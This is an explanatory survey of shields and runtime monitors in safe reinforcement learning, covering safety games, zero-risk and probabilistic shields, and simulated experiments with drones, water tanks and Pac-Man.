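# Shields and Runtime Monitors in Safe Reinforcement Learning: Absolute and Probabilistic Guarantees

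## What shields and runtime monitors do

A shield is a program that watches a learning agent and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to harm. It is a kind of runtime monitor, a program that observes a running system and reports whether the system has broken a rule. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It takes an action, receives a new situation and a numerical reward from the environment, and over many rounds works out which actions earn the most reward. This is acceptable in a board game, where a bad move loses a game, but less so for a drone near a building, because the drone learns about collisions by crashing.

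Some shields guarantee that harm never occurs, while others guarantee only that it is unlikely. Both guarantees hold only within a mathematical model of the environment, so the model has to be specified first.

### A drone on a windy grid

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery drone that flies over a city map. The map is a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, and some cells contain buildings. At each step the drone chooses north, east, south or west, but a southwest wind sometimes pushes it off course. If it chooses north in cell 4A, it moves to 4B with probability p and drifts into a building in 5B with probability 1 − p.

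This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the history and may be random. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. States that violate the safety rule, such as 5B, are called bad states.

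### Why a penalty is not enough

Subtracting a large number from the reward whenever the drone crashes cannot prevent crashes during training, because the agent learns of the penalty by incurring it. After training, the agent weighs the penalty against the reward it could gain by risking a crash. Suppose a shortcut past a building earns one extra unit of reward and ends in a collision with probability q. A penalty C makes the shortcut unattractive only if qC is greater than 1, so at q = 1/10,000 the penalty has to exceed 10,000. A designer who does not know q therefore cannot tell how large C should be.

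Several results give conditions under which the best solution of the penalised problem is also safe, a question that *Safe Value Functions* (2021) studies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers a deterministic environment. An agent that stays safe forever collects at least r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest reward per step. Under the paper's assumptions, some finite penalty C makes the value of every unsafe action lower than this bound, so an optimal policy takes only safe actions.

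The condition is harder to meet when violations are probabilistic. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that can ask for human oversight, with a cost c_ask for asking and c_over for the oversight. If every unsafe policy violates the rule with at least some fixed positive probability η, a sufficient penalty exists and must exceed (c_ask + c_over)/((1 − γ)η). When the costs add up to 1, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, the penalty must exceed 100,000. If the agent can randomise freely, no such η exists, because a policy can take the unsafe action with arbitrarily low probability.

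Learning algorithms often randomise their actions to keep exploring, and some add a bonus for randomness to the reward (entropy regularisation). *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that a large enough penalty recovers the exact safe solution without this bonus, but achieves safety only up to a tolerance δ greater than zero with it. Very large penalties can also make the learning signal noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious, according to *CSPO* (2026).

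These theorems all concern the optimal policy, which a trained neural network may not have found. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart for every crash into a wall. The unshielded car collected more reward as training went on but was still crashing when the simulation ended. The shielded car never crashed. In a grid world from the same paper, an unshielded robot with a large penalty did not reach the top score, but a shielded one did. These experiments are small and don't show that penalties always fail. In one of the drone simulations by Könighofer and colleagues, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, though only after many of them.

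### What a monitor can report

A monitor sees only the part of a run that has happened so far. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, set out the three verdicts that it can return about a rule:

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of what it has seen obeys the rule;
- violated, if every infinite continuation breaks the rule;
- not yet known, in all other cases.

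A monitor for the rule "the drone never collides" returns "violated" after a collision, and nothing that happens later can change that verdict. Before a collision the verdict is "not yet known", however long the drone has flown without incident, because it might still collide. A monitor for "the drone eventually reaches the depot" can confirm the rule when the drone arrives but can never refute it, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet might still do so.

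These are the standard examples of two classes of rules. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and every violation shows up after finitely many steps. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite part of a run can violate it, because the run could always continue in a way that brings about the good thing. For some rules, a monitor can never reach a verdict. Amjad and colleagues give the example "every request is eventually acknowledged". Whatever has happened so far, the rule would be broken if only requests followed and fulfilled if only acknowledgements followed, so the verdict always remains "not yet known".

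Adding a deadline to a liveness property makes it a safety property. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because, if the drone isn't there by minute 30, the rule has been broken. To handle such a rule, a designer includes in the state whatever history the rule depends on. Here, a state consists of the drone's cell and the minutes elapsed, and the bad states are those in which time has run out and the drone is not at the target. The same construction works for other rules about time, such as one requiring a valve to stay open for three seconds, so the theory of shields can be stated simply in terms of avoiding bad states.

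Most rules that people care about combine safety and liveness. Amjad and colleagues give a new, computer-checked proof of the classic theorem that every property of infinite runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Shields mostly enforce the safety part. They can help with liveness by keeping the agent out of states from which it can no longer reach the goal, for instance by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way. But whether the drone flies to the depot still depends on the agent. Könighofer and colleagues mention that it is enough to assume the agent keeps trying every action the shield permits with some probability. Without such an assumption, the shield has to force the agent toward the goal at some point, and it may do so too early, just before the agent would have got there by itself.

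### Acting before the violation

A report of a collision that has already happened is of little use to the drone. To reach a verdict earlier, the monitor needs a model of the system. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes predictive monitors, which consider only continuations that the model allows. If a car is heading for a cliff too fast to stop in time, it goes over the edge in every physically possible continuation, so the monitor gives the verdict "violated" while the car is still on the road.

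That is still too late for a shield, which has to intervene while it can still prevent a violation. To do this, it must distinguish what the agent chooses from what the environment chooses, which a monitor's verdicts do not. For example, if the drone in cell 4A can only fly north or east, flying east takes it into a building regardless of the wind, and flying north takes it into one if the wind blows. A predictive monitor has to return "not yet known" here, because without wind the drone can fly north to 4B and may clear the building. But no action in 4A rules out a collision. A shield that must exclude all risk therefore has to keep the drone out of 4A and out of any cell from which the wind can force it into 4A. It finds these cells by working backwards from the bad states.

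Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow is up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of full inflow add 6 litres, so the level can rise from 93 to 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it could reach 100, which is not. A monitor that checked only the current level would report no violation at 94 litres.

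### Before or after the agent's choice

A designer can put the shield in one of two places. In pre-shielding, the shield computes the list of safe actions in the current state and the agent chooses from that list. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield checks the choice, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe action. (Alshiekh and colleagues speak of preemptive and post-posed shielding.)

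Pre-shielding leaves the final choice of action to the agent, but the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions as input. Several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding can work without giving the agent any information about the shield, so it also works for a finished policy that no longer learns. During training, however, the agent may attribute the result of the shield's action to the action it chose itself. One fix is to credit the reward to the action the shield carried out. Another is to have the agent submit a ranking of actions and the shield take the highest-ranked safe one.

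Alshiekh and colleagues also consider how to reward the agent when the shield replaces its action. The designer can punish the agent for proposing the unsafe action, or give it the reward for the substitute. If the agent receives the substitute's reward, it never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, and its final policy may well include them. Punishment discourages unsafe actions but does not guarantee that they disappear. The shield therefore has to stay on after training under either scheme.

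In both places, a good shield interferes as little as possible. As long as the agent proposes only safe actions, it behaves as it would without a shield.

### The two guarantees

An absolute guarantee means that, whatever policy the agent brings, no run of the shielded agent in the model ever reaches a bad state.

A probabilistic guarantee means that, whatever the agent's policy, the shielded agent reaches a bad state in the model with probability at most ν. This bound covers the whole run, so "safe with probability 0.9" means ν = 0.1. Designers often count only the first h steps, where the horizon h might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

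The phrase "whatever policy the agent brings" matters in both definitions because the designer of a shield usually doesn't know what the agent will learn. It also makes the probabilistic guarantee harder to provide. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that standard probabilistic shields do not provide this guarantee, because they limit the risk that remains after each action, and small risks add up over a run.

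For safety properties in a finite model, reaching a bad state with probability zero is the same as never reaching one. This equivalence doesn't hold for all events, since a fair coin tossed forever could come up tails every time, even though the probability of that is zero. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives the probability of a finite path as the probability of the starting state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. Suppose the drone starts in 3A, has a 0.95 probability of not being blown off course at each step, and follows a policy that chooses north or east by tossing a fair coin. The path that goes east to 4A and then north, with the wind blowing the drone into 5B, has probability 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.012.

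If a run reaches a bad state, it does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability. The product of those probabilities is also positive, so if the probability of reaching a bad state is zero, no run reaches one. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) uses the same argument. The argument does not apply to liveness, because a liveness violation takes infinitely many steps. For example, a drone that gets through a headwind with probability one half at each attempt will reach the depot with probability one, even though there is a possible run in which it never arrives.

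*Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* also notes that if policies can bring the probability of harm arbitrarily close to zero, then some policy makes harm impossible. So if no policy can rule out harm from a given state, that state carries a fixed minimum risk above zero under every policy. A designer who wants an absolute guarantee needs to know only which transitions are possible, not their exact probabilities, but a mistake about which are possible invalidates the guarantee.

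### Where the idea came from

The idea of one controller restricting another's options predates its use in machine learning. In the theory of supervisory control that Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham published in 1987, a supervisor observes the events that the controlled system generates and can disable some of them, but it cannot force any event to happen. Later methods for enforcing rules in software either halted the program at a violation or delayed its actions until they were known to be harmless.

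Neither method suits a circuit that must produce an output at every tick. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shield under its present name for such systems. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road, which is too complicated to verify in full. Two of the controller's rules are that the roads never have green at the same time and that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield for these two rules is small. It gives the highway green if the controller asks for it and no emergency vehicle is approaching. It gives the farm road green under the same conditions, provided the controller has not also asked for green on the highway. The rest of the controller can stay as it is and needs no proof.

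Alshiekh and colleagues applied the construction to reinforcement learning in 2017, with the learning agent in place of the circuit. In 2018 Nathan Fulton and André Platzer published a closely related method for continuous systems, which they had developed independently. Their method uses a theorem prover to establish which actions are safe.

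## The case for ruling out all risk

The designer of the delivery drone may know that the wind comes from the southwest but not how often it pushes the drone off course, and there may be little data on this before the drone has flown. This is a reason to seek an absolute guarantee, because such a guarantee depends only on which gusts are possible.

To find a shield that gives this guarantee, the designer treats the environment as an opponent. This opponent sees where the drone is and which action it has just chosen, then picks the most harmful outcome that the model allows. A drone that is safe against this opponent is safe in any weather the model covers, and around a second drone whose pilot flies erratically, if the model covers that too. The guarantee also holds when how often each outcome occurs changes, for instance between summer and winter, because the designer didn't use those frequencies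 to find the shield.

### Working backwards from the building

Könighofer and colleagues turn the MDP into a two-player game by removing the probabilities. In the MDP, a drone that flies north from 3A arrives in 3B with probability p and in 4B with probability 1 − p. In the game, the drone picks north, and the environment then picks 3B or 4B. Every outcome with a positive probability becomes a possible move for the environment, so an outcome with a chance of one in a million counts as much as one with a chance of one half. The drone wins if the play never reaches a bad state. Games with this winning condition are called safety games, and a standard algorithm solves them:

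1. Mark every bad state as dangerous.
2. Go through the unmarked states. If every action in a state has at least one possible outcome that is already marked, mark that state too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

Let Post(s, a) be the set of possible next states after action a in state s. The algorithm starts with D₀, the set of bad states, and computes D₁, D₂ and so on. Each D_{k+1} consists of D_k and every state s such that, for each action a, Post(s, a) contains a state in D_k. The algorithm stops when D_{k+1} equals D_k, which is called a fixpoint. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can avoid bad states forever, whatever the environment does.

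On the drone map, cells 5A and 5B contain a building, and in this part of the map the drone flies only north or east. The first pass marks 4A, where neither action rules out a collision. If the building also extended north into 5C, the first pass would mark 4B as well, because the wind can push a drone from there into 5C whether it flies north or east. The second pass would then mark 3A, because the wind can push the drone from there into 4B under either action. A shield that tolerates no risk would therefore have to keep the drone out of 3A, even though 3A is two moves from the building.

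Suppose instead that all the cells north of row B are safe. A drone in 4B can fly north without danger, so 4B stays unmarked, and so does 3A. In 3A the shield allows north, which ends in 3B or 4B, but forbids east, which takes the drone to 4A if there is no wind. On the full map in the survey by Könighofer and colleagues, the dangerous area includes cells from which the wind needs three steps to force a collision.

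The algorithm always stops, because the number of states is finite and every pass except the last marks at least one new state. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph.

Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, since otherwise step 2 would have marked it, and allowed actions lead only to unmarked states. A run that starts in the winning region therefore stays there, and so never reaches a bad state. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it holds for both untrained and trained agents.

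Alshiekh and colleagues show that the model behind the game can be quite coarse. It need not reproduce the MDP in which the agent learns, as long as it allows everything that can happen there. It can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states or the designer knows the environment only roughly. For the water tank, they combine a model of the water level in one-litre steps with the rule about the valve, which gives a game with 602 states. Their shield blocks closing the valve, for example, when the tank holds about 3 litres. The valve would have to stay closed for three seconds, and the outflow can be as high as 1 litre per second, so the tank could run dry. The outflow might also be zero during those seconds, but the shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is.

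The environment might do something that the model excludes, such as adding 5 litres of water in a second. Alshiekh and colleagues count any such play as a win for the shield. Otherwise, the algorithm would block actions because of events that the designer has declared impossible. But the rule also means that the shield's guarantee no longer holds once such an event has occurred.

### One shield that is safe and fully permissive

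A shield that blocks everything except landing would keep the drone safe but make it useless. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* therefore requires a shield to be both safe, meaning that it turns every policy into a safe one, and permissive, meaning that it leaves every safe policy unchanged. When the whole-run bound ν is zero, the shield that keeps the agent in the winning region meets both requirements, a result the paper credits to Alshiekh and colleagues. For every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield meets both.

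The zero-risk shield is permissive because it blocks an action only if one of the possible outcomes is a dangerous state, from which every policy carries some minimum risk. A policy that would take a blocked action is therefore unsafe. If the algorithm marked the dangerous state in pass k and every possible outcome has probability at least w, the minimum risk is at least w^k, because k harmful outcomes in a row are enough to reach a bad state. In the version of the map with a building in 5C, the second pass marks 3A. If the wind blows the drone off course with probability 0.05, every policy has a risk of at least 0.05², or 0.0025, once the drone enters 3A.

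The shield can make this decision from the current state and the possible outcomes of the proposed action, without a record of how the agent got there. This is because a policy has zero risk exactly when every state it can reach lies in the winning region, which the shield can check one state at a time. If the bound on the whole run is positive instead, the risk that the agent takes if the wind blows and the risk that it takes if the wind doesn't blow both count toward the same total. The shield observes only one of these cases, so it cannot determine how much of the total the agent would have used in the other.

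A local check also keeps the shielded environment an MDP, just with fewer actions, because the allowed actions depend only on the current state of the game. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that any learning algorithm that provably converges in ordinary MDPs therefore still converges behind the shield, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state where that matters and the shield does not change how it corrects actions over time.

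However, the shield is "fully permissive" only relative to its model. For every action that their shield blocks, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action carries a positive risk. The real environment may be safer than this MDP, so the shield can block harmless actions, and it blocks more of them when the model is coarser. For example, if the inflow to a water tank never exceeds 1 litre per second, it would be safe to open the valve at 94 litres, but a shield whose model only gives the limit of 2 litres per second must forbid it.

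### Which rules a shield can enforce

The rules so far have all been safety properties. Computer security researchers have found that whether a program that intervenes at runtime can enforce other kinds of rules depends on what the program can do. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker set two requirements for such a monitor, much like the two for shields. It must be sound, meaning that the behaviour visible from outside always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not alter the meaning of a run that already obeys the rule.

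Some monitors can only halt the program. Schneider, who gave the first formal model of them, showed that they can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce, for example, the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. When the program opens a file, the rule is broken if the run ends there and satisfied if the program later closes the file. A monitor that halts the program at this point cuts off valid runs. If it lets the program continue, the file may stay open forever, and there is never a point at which the monitor can be sure of that. The same problem arises for every rule under which a forbidden run can still grow into a permitted one. It does not arise for safety properties, because nothing that happens later can repair a violation.

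Ligatti and colleagues found that sound monitors can enforce every safety property a computer can check except one, the property that every run violates, including the run in which the program does nothing. A similar problem arises for a shield if the agent starts outside the winning region, because no choice of actions then rules out a violation.

More powerful monitors can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) describes this as freezing actions and releasing them later. To enforce the rule that every payment must eventually have a receipt, for example, a monitor can hold back each payment until the program issues the receipt, and then release both. If the receipt never comes, the payment never goes out, and the rule still holds. Ligatti and colleagues proved that monitors of this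 kind enforce infinite renewal properties, which include all safety properties, some liveness properties, and some that are neither. *Enforcement Monitoring wrt. the Safety-Progress Classification of Properties*, also by Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, gives a procedure for building such monitors for safety properties, guarantee properties (something good happens at least once) and response properties (something good happens again and again, as when every request gets an answer).

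A drone gains little from this extra power because, like the traffic-light controller, it must do something at every step. Even halting has consequences, since a drone that cuts its motors falls. A shield for a physical system can suppress an action only by immediately inserting another, but it has a model of the environment, which lets it act several steps before a violation.

Könighofer and colleagues assume that the agent keeps trying every permitted action. Under this assumption, a shield can still get the drone to the depot by keeping it in states from which the depot is reachable. From each such state, some sequence of fewer than n moves leads to the depot, where n is the number of states. If each move in the sequence occurs with probability at least c, the whole sequence occurs with probability at least c^n. When the drone can recharge on the way, it can try as many times as it needs,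 and the probability that k attempts in a row fail is at most (1 − c^n)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

This argument works only if c is positive, so it fails against the opponent from the safety game, who could blow the drone back from the depot every time. For liveness, the designer has to assume that helpful winds occur with some positive probability, however small. The liveness result therefore depends on a stronger assumption than the promise never to collide.

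### Shielded agents in simulation

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings. The first consists of two grid worlds in which a robot must visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On the 9-by-9 grid, it must not hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. On the 15-by-9 grid, it must avoid the walls and a second robot that circles the centre. Computing the shields took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded robots finished some episodes with negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

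How the shield was set up affected what the robots learned. On the 15 by 9 grid, the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty when the shield rejected some of them did best, and it was the only shielded robot to find the optimal path. Robots that proposed a single action, or that were penalized for each rejected action, settled on worse paths. Ranking speeds up learning because the robot can update its estimates for up to four actions in one step.

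The second setting is the simulated car mentioned earlier. It moves 3 pixels per step in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, turns by at most 7.5 degrees, and learns with a neural network. The shield receives only information about which sides of the car have a wall within 60 pixels. That was enough to prevent every crash, and the shielded car also learned faster than the unshielded one.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that collects divers. The shield required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and prevented it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shielded agent scored about as well as the unshielded one and broke neither rule. In the water tank, where the agent learns to save heating energy, two learning algorithms found an optimal policy both with and without a shield, but much sooner with one.

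The absence of violations follows from the proof, at least in the grid worlds, where the shield had an exact model. It is weak evidence about environments that are hard to model. The learning curves are more informative, because the proof doesn't imply that a shielded agent learns faster than an unshielded one, or even as fast. But all four settings are small. In the submarine setting, the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A real submarine's shield would lack that advantage.

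Könighofer and colleagues chose a setting in which the worst-case view is easier to justify. The agent's drone delivers packages on a grid with buildings and a second drone. The shield assumes that the second drone is trying to collide with the first, so its guarantee holds however the second drone flies. The agent receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each collision, and a small penalty for every step. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided. It also reached its final performance in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took to reach a similar reward. The shield had solved the difficult part of the task, avoiding the second drone, before training began.

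Here, planning for the worst did not reduce the agent's reward in the end. The grid had enough room to escape a hostile drone and still make the delivery. In a narrow corridor, assuming the worst could leave the first drone with nowhere to go.

### What the guarantee requires

An absolute guarantee carries over from the model to a real system only if all of the following conditions hold.

- The model includes every outcome that can occur. Extra outcomes make the shield stricter but do no other harm, whereas a missing one can make the guarantee false. The model must also mark the right states as bad. As Könighofer and colleagues remark, a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.
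- The shield knows the current state, or at least everything about it that matters for safety. A drone that is in 4A but appears to be in 2A gets the wrong list of actions.
- A safe action is always available. Inside the winning region this follows from the construction, so what the designer has to check is that the system starts there.
- Disturbances have a limit. The shield for the water tank exists because the inflow never exceeds 2 litres per second. If any amount of water could arrive within a second, the tank could overflow from every level, and the winning region would be empty.
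- Every action passes through the shield, during training as well as afterwards. An agent with a second way of controlling the motors is not shielded.
- A computer can solve the game in the time and memory available.

The last condition is demanding despite the linear running time, because the number of states grows quickly with the number of objects. One drone on a map of 6 by 6 cells has 36 possible positions. Two drones have 36², or 1,296, joint positions, and six have about 2.2 billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, while real applications may need far more. Designers can often shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature and the location of the target, which matter for the drone's delivery but not for collisions.

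Several of these conditions often fail in practice, most obviously when the model is wrong, when sensors show only part of the state, or when noise has no upper limit.

### When the worst case rules out too much

The main objection to zero-risk shields is that they may forbid nearly every action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* measured how often this happens in four simulated tasks: a corridor of 5 by 3 cells with slippery ground and a pit, two drone deliveries, and a device that has to serve requests on a limited battery. Each task was tested with an agent trained only for reward, a cautious agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. A zero-risk policy existed in every task, so there was always an action the shield could allow. In one of the drone tasks, the shield let through 98.7 per cent of the cautious agent's actions. In the corridor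 it let through only 2 per cent for both the cautious and the reward-seeking agent, even though the cautious agent would have fallen into the pit with a probability of only 0.125 without a shield.

In other environments, no action is safe. Könighofer and colleagues mention sensors and motors that fail rarely but with catastrophic results. A shield built from a model that omits these failures underestimates the risk. If the model includes them, the opponent can make the sensor fail at the worst possible moment on every flight. When such a failure can cause a crash from anywhere on the map, the algorithm marks every cell as dangerous, and the only zero-risk policy is to leave the drone on the ground.

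A defender can answer that the shield blocks only actions that carry a real risk within the model, so a low pass rate may be due more to the agent than to the shield. In the second drone task, the shield let through 16 per cent of the reward-seeking agent's actions, which is hard to call overcautious when that agent would have crashed with probability 0.912. Tolerating a little risk does not always help, either. In the corridor, even a risk bound of 0.05 gained the reward-seeking agent nothing. In the other drone task, the zero-risk shield let through 20.7 per cent of that agent's actions, and the most permissive shield that kept the risk of the whole run below 0.01 let through only 21.8 per cent. The same change of shield raised the cautious agent's pass rate from 55.4 to 83 per cent. So the objection holds mainly for agents that are already fairly safe, which are also the agents one would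 most like to leave alone.

Defenders can also change the system so that a safe action exists. Suppose the drone can land in any wind, in any cell without a building. The algorithm's first pass then marks nothing new, because landing is always safe, and the winning region grows to cover the whole map apart from the buildings. In 3A the drone may now fly north or east. If it ends up in 4A, it has to land and fails to make the delivery, but nobody is harmed. Engineers build in such fallbacks anyway. A car that can always brake to a standstill in the space ahead has a similar one.

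Where no fallback exists, the designer can assume limits on the opponent, for example that gusts never exceed a certain strength or that a sensor never fails during a flight. The guarantee then depends on an assumption that anyone can read and dispute. The shield can also report when it observes something the assumption excludes, which gives operators a reason to ground the drone. This reply is weaker than the other two, because someone still has to judge that strong gusts are too rare to worry about. That is a judgement about probability, even if no number appears in the model, and the guarantee does not cover the remaining risk. Nobody could defend such an assumption about a wind that blows the drone off course on one move in twenty. If the drone also has no safe fallback, no shield can promise zero risk, and Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement where possible.

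## The case for a risk limit on each action

A shield that rules out all risk may have to keep a drone on the ground, because a badly timed sensor or motor failure could cause a crash. Ignoring such faults would be too optimistic, so in their survey Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning each fault a probability and keeping the probability of a crash low.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, that an agent allowed to take small risks early on can explore more efficiently, which may lower its risk in the long term. In one of their examples, an autonomous taxi's safety rule limits the probability of a collision with other cars to 0.5 per cent.

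### Minimal risk

To apply such a limit, a shield has to calculate the risk of a single action. Flying north from 3A has no fixed risk, because whether the drone crashes also depends on its later actions, which are unknown when the shield evaluates this one. Könighofer and colleagues calculate the risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. The result is the minimal risk, V_min, the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve.

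They count this probability over a horizon of h steps. If a motor fails with probability 1 in 100,000 at each step, a drone that flies forever will eventually lose the motor, whatever its policy. If that failure always caused a crash, V_min without a horizon would be 1 everywhere, and the shield couldn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Over 1,000 steps, the risk from the motor is only about 0.01. Jansen and colleagues also favor a short horizon because their model is an approximation, and its errors accumulate over longer runs.

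The shield can compute V_min(s, h) from the values for a horizon one step shorter:

- If s is a bad state, V_min(s, h) = 1.
- If s is any other state and h = 0, V_min(s, 0) = 0.
- In all other cases, V_min(s, h) is the smallest value of R(s, a, h) over all actions a, where R(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_min(s′, h − 1).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. R(s, a, h) is the minimal risk that remains once the agent has committed to action a.

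Take the version of the drone map with buildings in 5A, 5B and 5C, and let the wind blow the drone off course with probability 0.05. From 4A and 4B, flying east always ends in a building. From 4B, flying north ends in one with probability 0.05 and is otherwise safe. From 4A, flying north ends in a building with probability 0.05 and otherwise leads to 4B, where the drone faces another risk of 0.05, so the total over two steps is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. The recursion gives these values of R:

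| Cell and action | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, north | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4A, north | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| 3A, north | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 3A, east | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0951 |

Both actions in 3A look harmless over a horizon of one step, but over three steps flying east is almost forty times as risky as flying north. The computing time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. Where exact values cannot be computed, the shield can use upper bounds, though it may then block more actions than necessary.

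### A fixed limit on the remaining risk

Könighofer and colleagues allow an action if R(s, a, h), the minimal risk that remains after it, is at most ε. With a horizon of three steps and ε = 0.01, the drone in 3A may fly north but not east. With ε = 0.1, it may do either, and it may also fly north from 4A and 4B. The zero-risk shield would keep it out of 3A.

A drone with a zero-risk shield always has an allowed action, as long as it starts in the winning region. The ε rule doesn't ensure this, because R averages over the possible outcomes. With ε = 0.01, the rule allows the drone to fly north from 3A, but the wind pushes it into 4B with probability 0.05. Even the safest action in 4B has a risk of 0.05, so the rule allows none of them. The shield then needs a fallback, and the survey suggests either a fixed action, such as landing or braking, or the safest action available.

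Later work uses much the same rule. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. If no action meets the limit, its shield allows the safest action and any other whose risk is within a margin κ of it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly falls back on the actions within κ of the safest.

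The survey demonstrates the rule on a larger drone map, where the agent must deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind displaces the drone with probability 0.05. The shields look 20 steps ahead and use ε = 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings, where the risk of a crash was relatively high. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With ε = 0, it flew all the way around the buildings and earned a lower reward.

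Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes during training. The agents trained with the two shields that allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with ε = 0. This result supports a risk limit, but it comes from a single map on which a small detour removes most of the danger.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

Jansen and colleagues chose a different rule, the δ-shield, which has no fixed limit. It compares each action with the safest one available in the same state and allows action a if

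δ · R(s, a, h) ≤ V_min(s, h),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5 it allows any action that carries at most twice the minimal risk.

They preferred this rule because of states in which every action carries a large risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020), a preprint of the same work, points out that one action in such a state may still be relatively safe. A fixed limit below all of these risks would block every action, but the δ-shield always allows the safest one, whatever the value of δ. In 4A, for instance, it lets the drone fly north at a risk of 0.0975 and, unless δ is below about 0.1, prevents it from flying east into the building.

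A risk limit on each action also simplifies computation. The shield never removes the safest action, so V_min is the same with and without the shield, and a program can work out the allowed actions for each state separately. It can store the risks in a table and change δ during a run. Jansen and colleagues change δ to weaken the shield when the agent stops making progress, and restore the old value once progress resumes.

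A ratio is too strict when the danger is small and too lax when it is large. If the safest action has a risk of 0.0001, a shield with δ = 0.5 blocks an action with a risk of 0.0003, even though few operators would worry about it. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, the same shield allows an action with a risk of 0.8. Jansen and colleagues let δ vary from state to state, so a designer can require the safest action in critical situations, but someone must then decide which situations are critical.

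When V_min is zero, the condition becomes δ · R(s, a, h) ≤ 0, which only zero-risk actions satisfy if δ is positive. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, a zero-risk policy existed in all four simulated tasks, so this δ-shield blocked every risky action, just as the zero-risk shield did. The paper therefore also tests an additive version, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the minimal risk rather than their ratio.

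### Pac-Man and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. The agent received 10 points for each dot and lost one point per step. A game ended when the agent had collected every dot, which earned it 500 points, or when a ghost caught it, which lost it 500.

To predict the ghosts, the researchers watched them in small mazes and counted how often each ghost made each move, depending on roughly where the agent was relative to it. They used these counts to set the probabilities in an MDP of any larger maze. The shield's model left out the dots, which don't affect whether a ghost catches the agent. For the classic maze, this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The program calculated the risk from each ghost separately over the next ten steps, then combined the results.

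The agents used a simple learning algorithm whose only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and two warnings about nearby ghosts. The table gives the results for 300 training games in each maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
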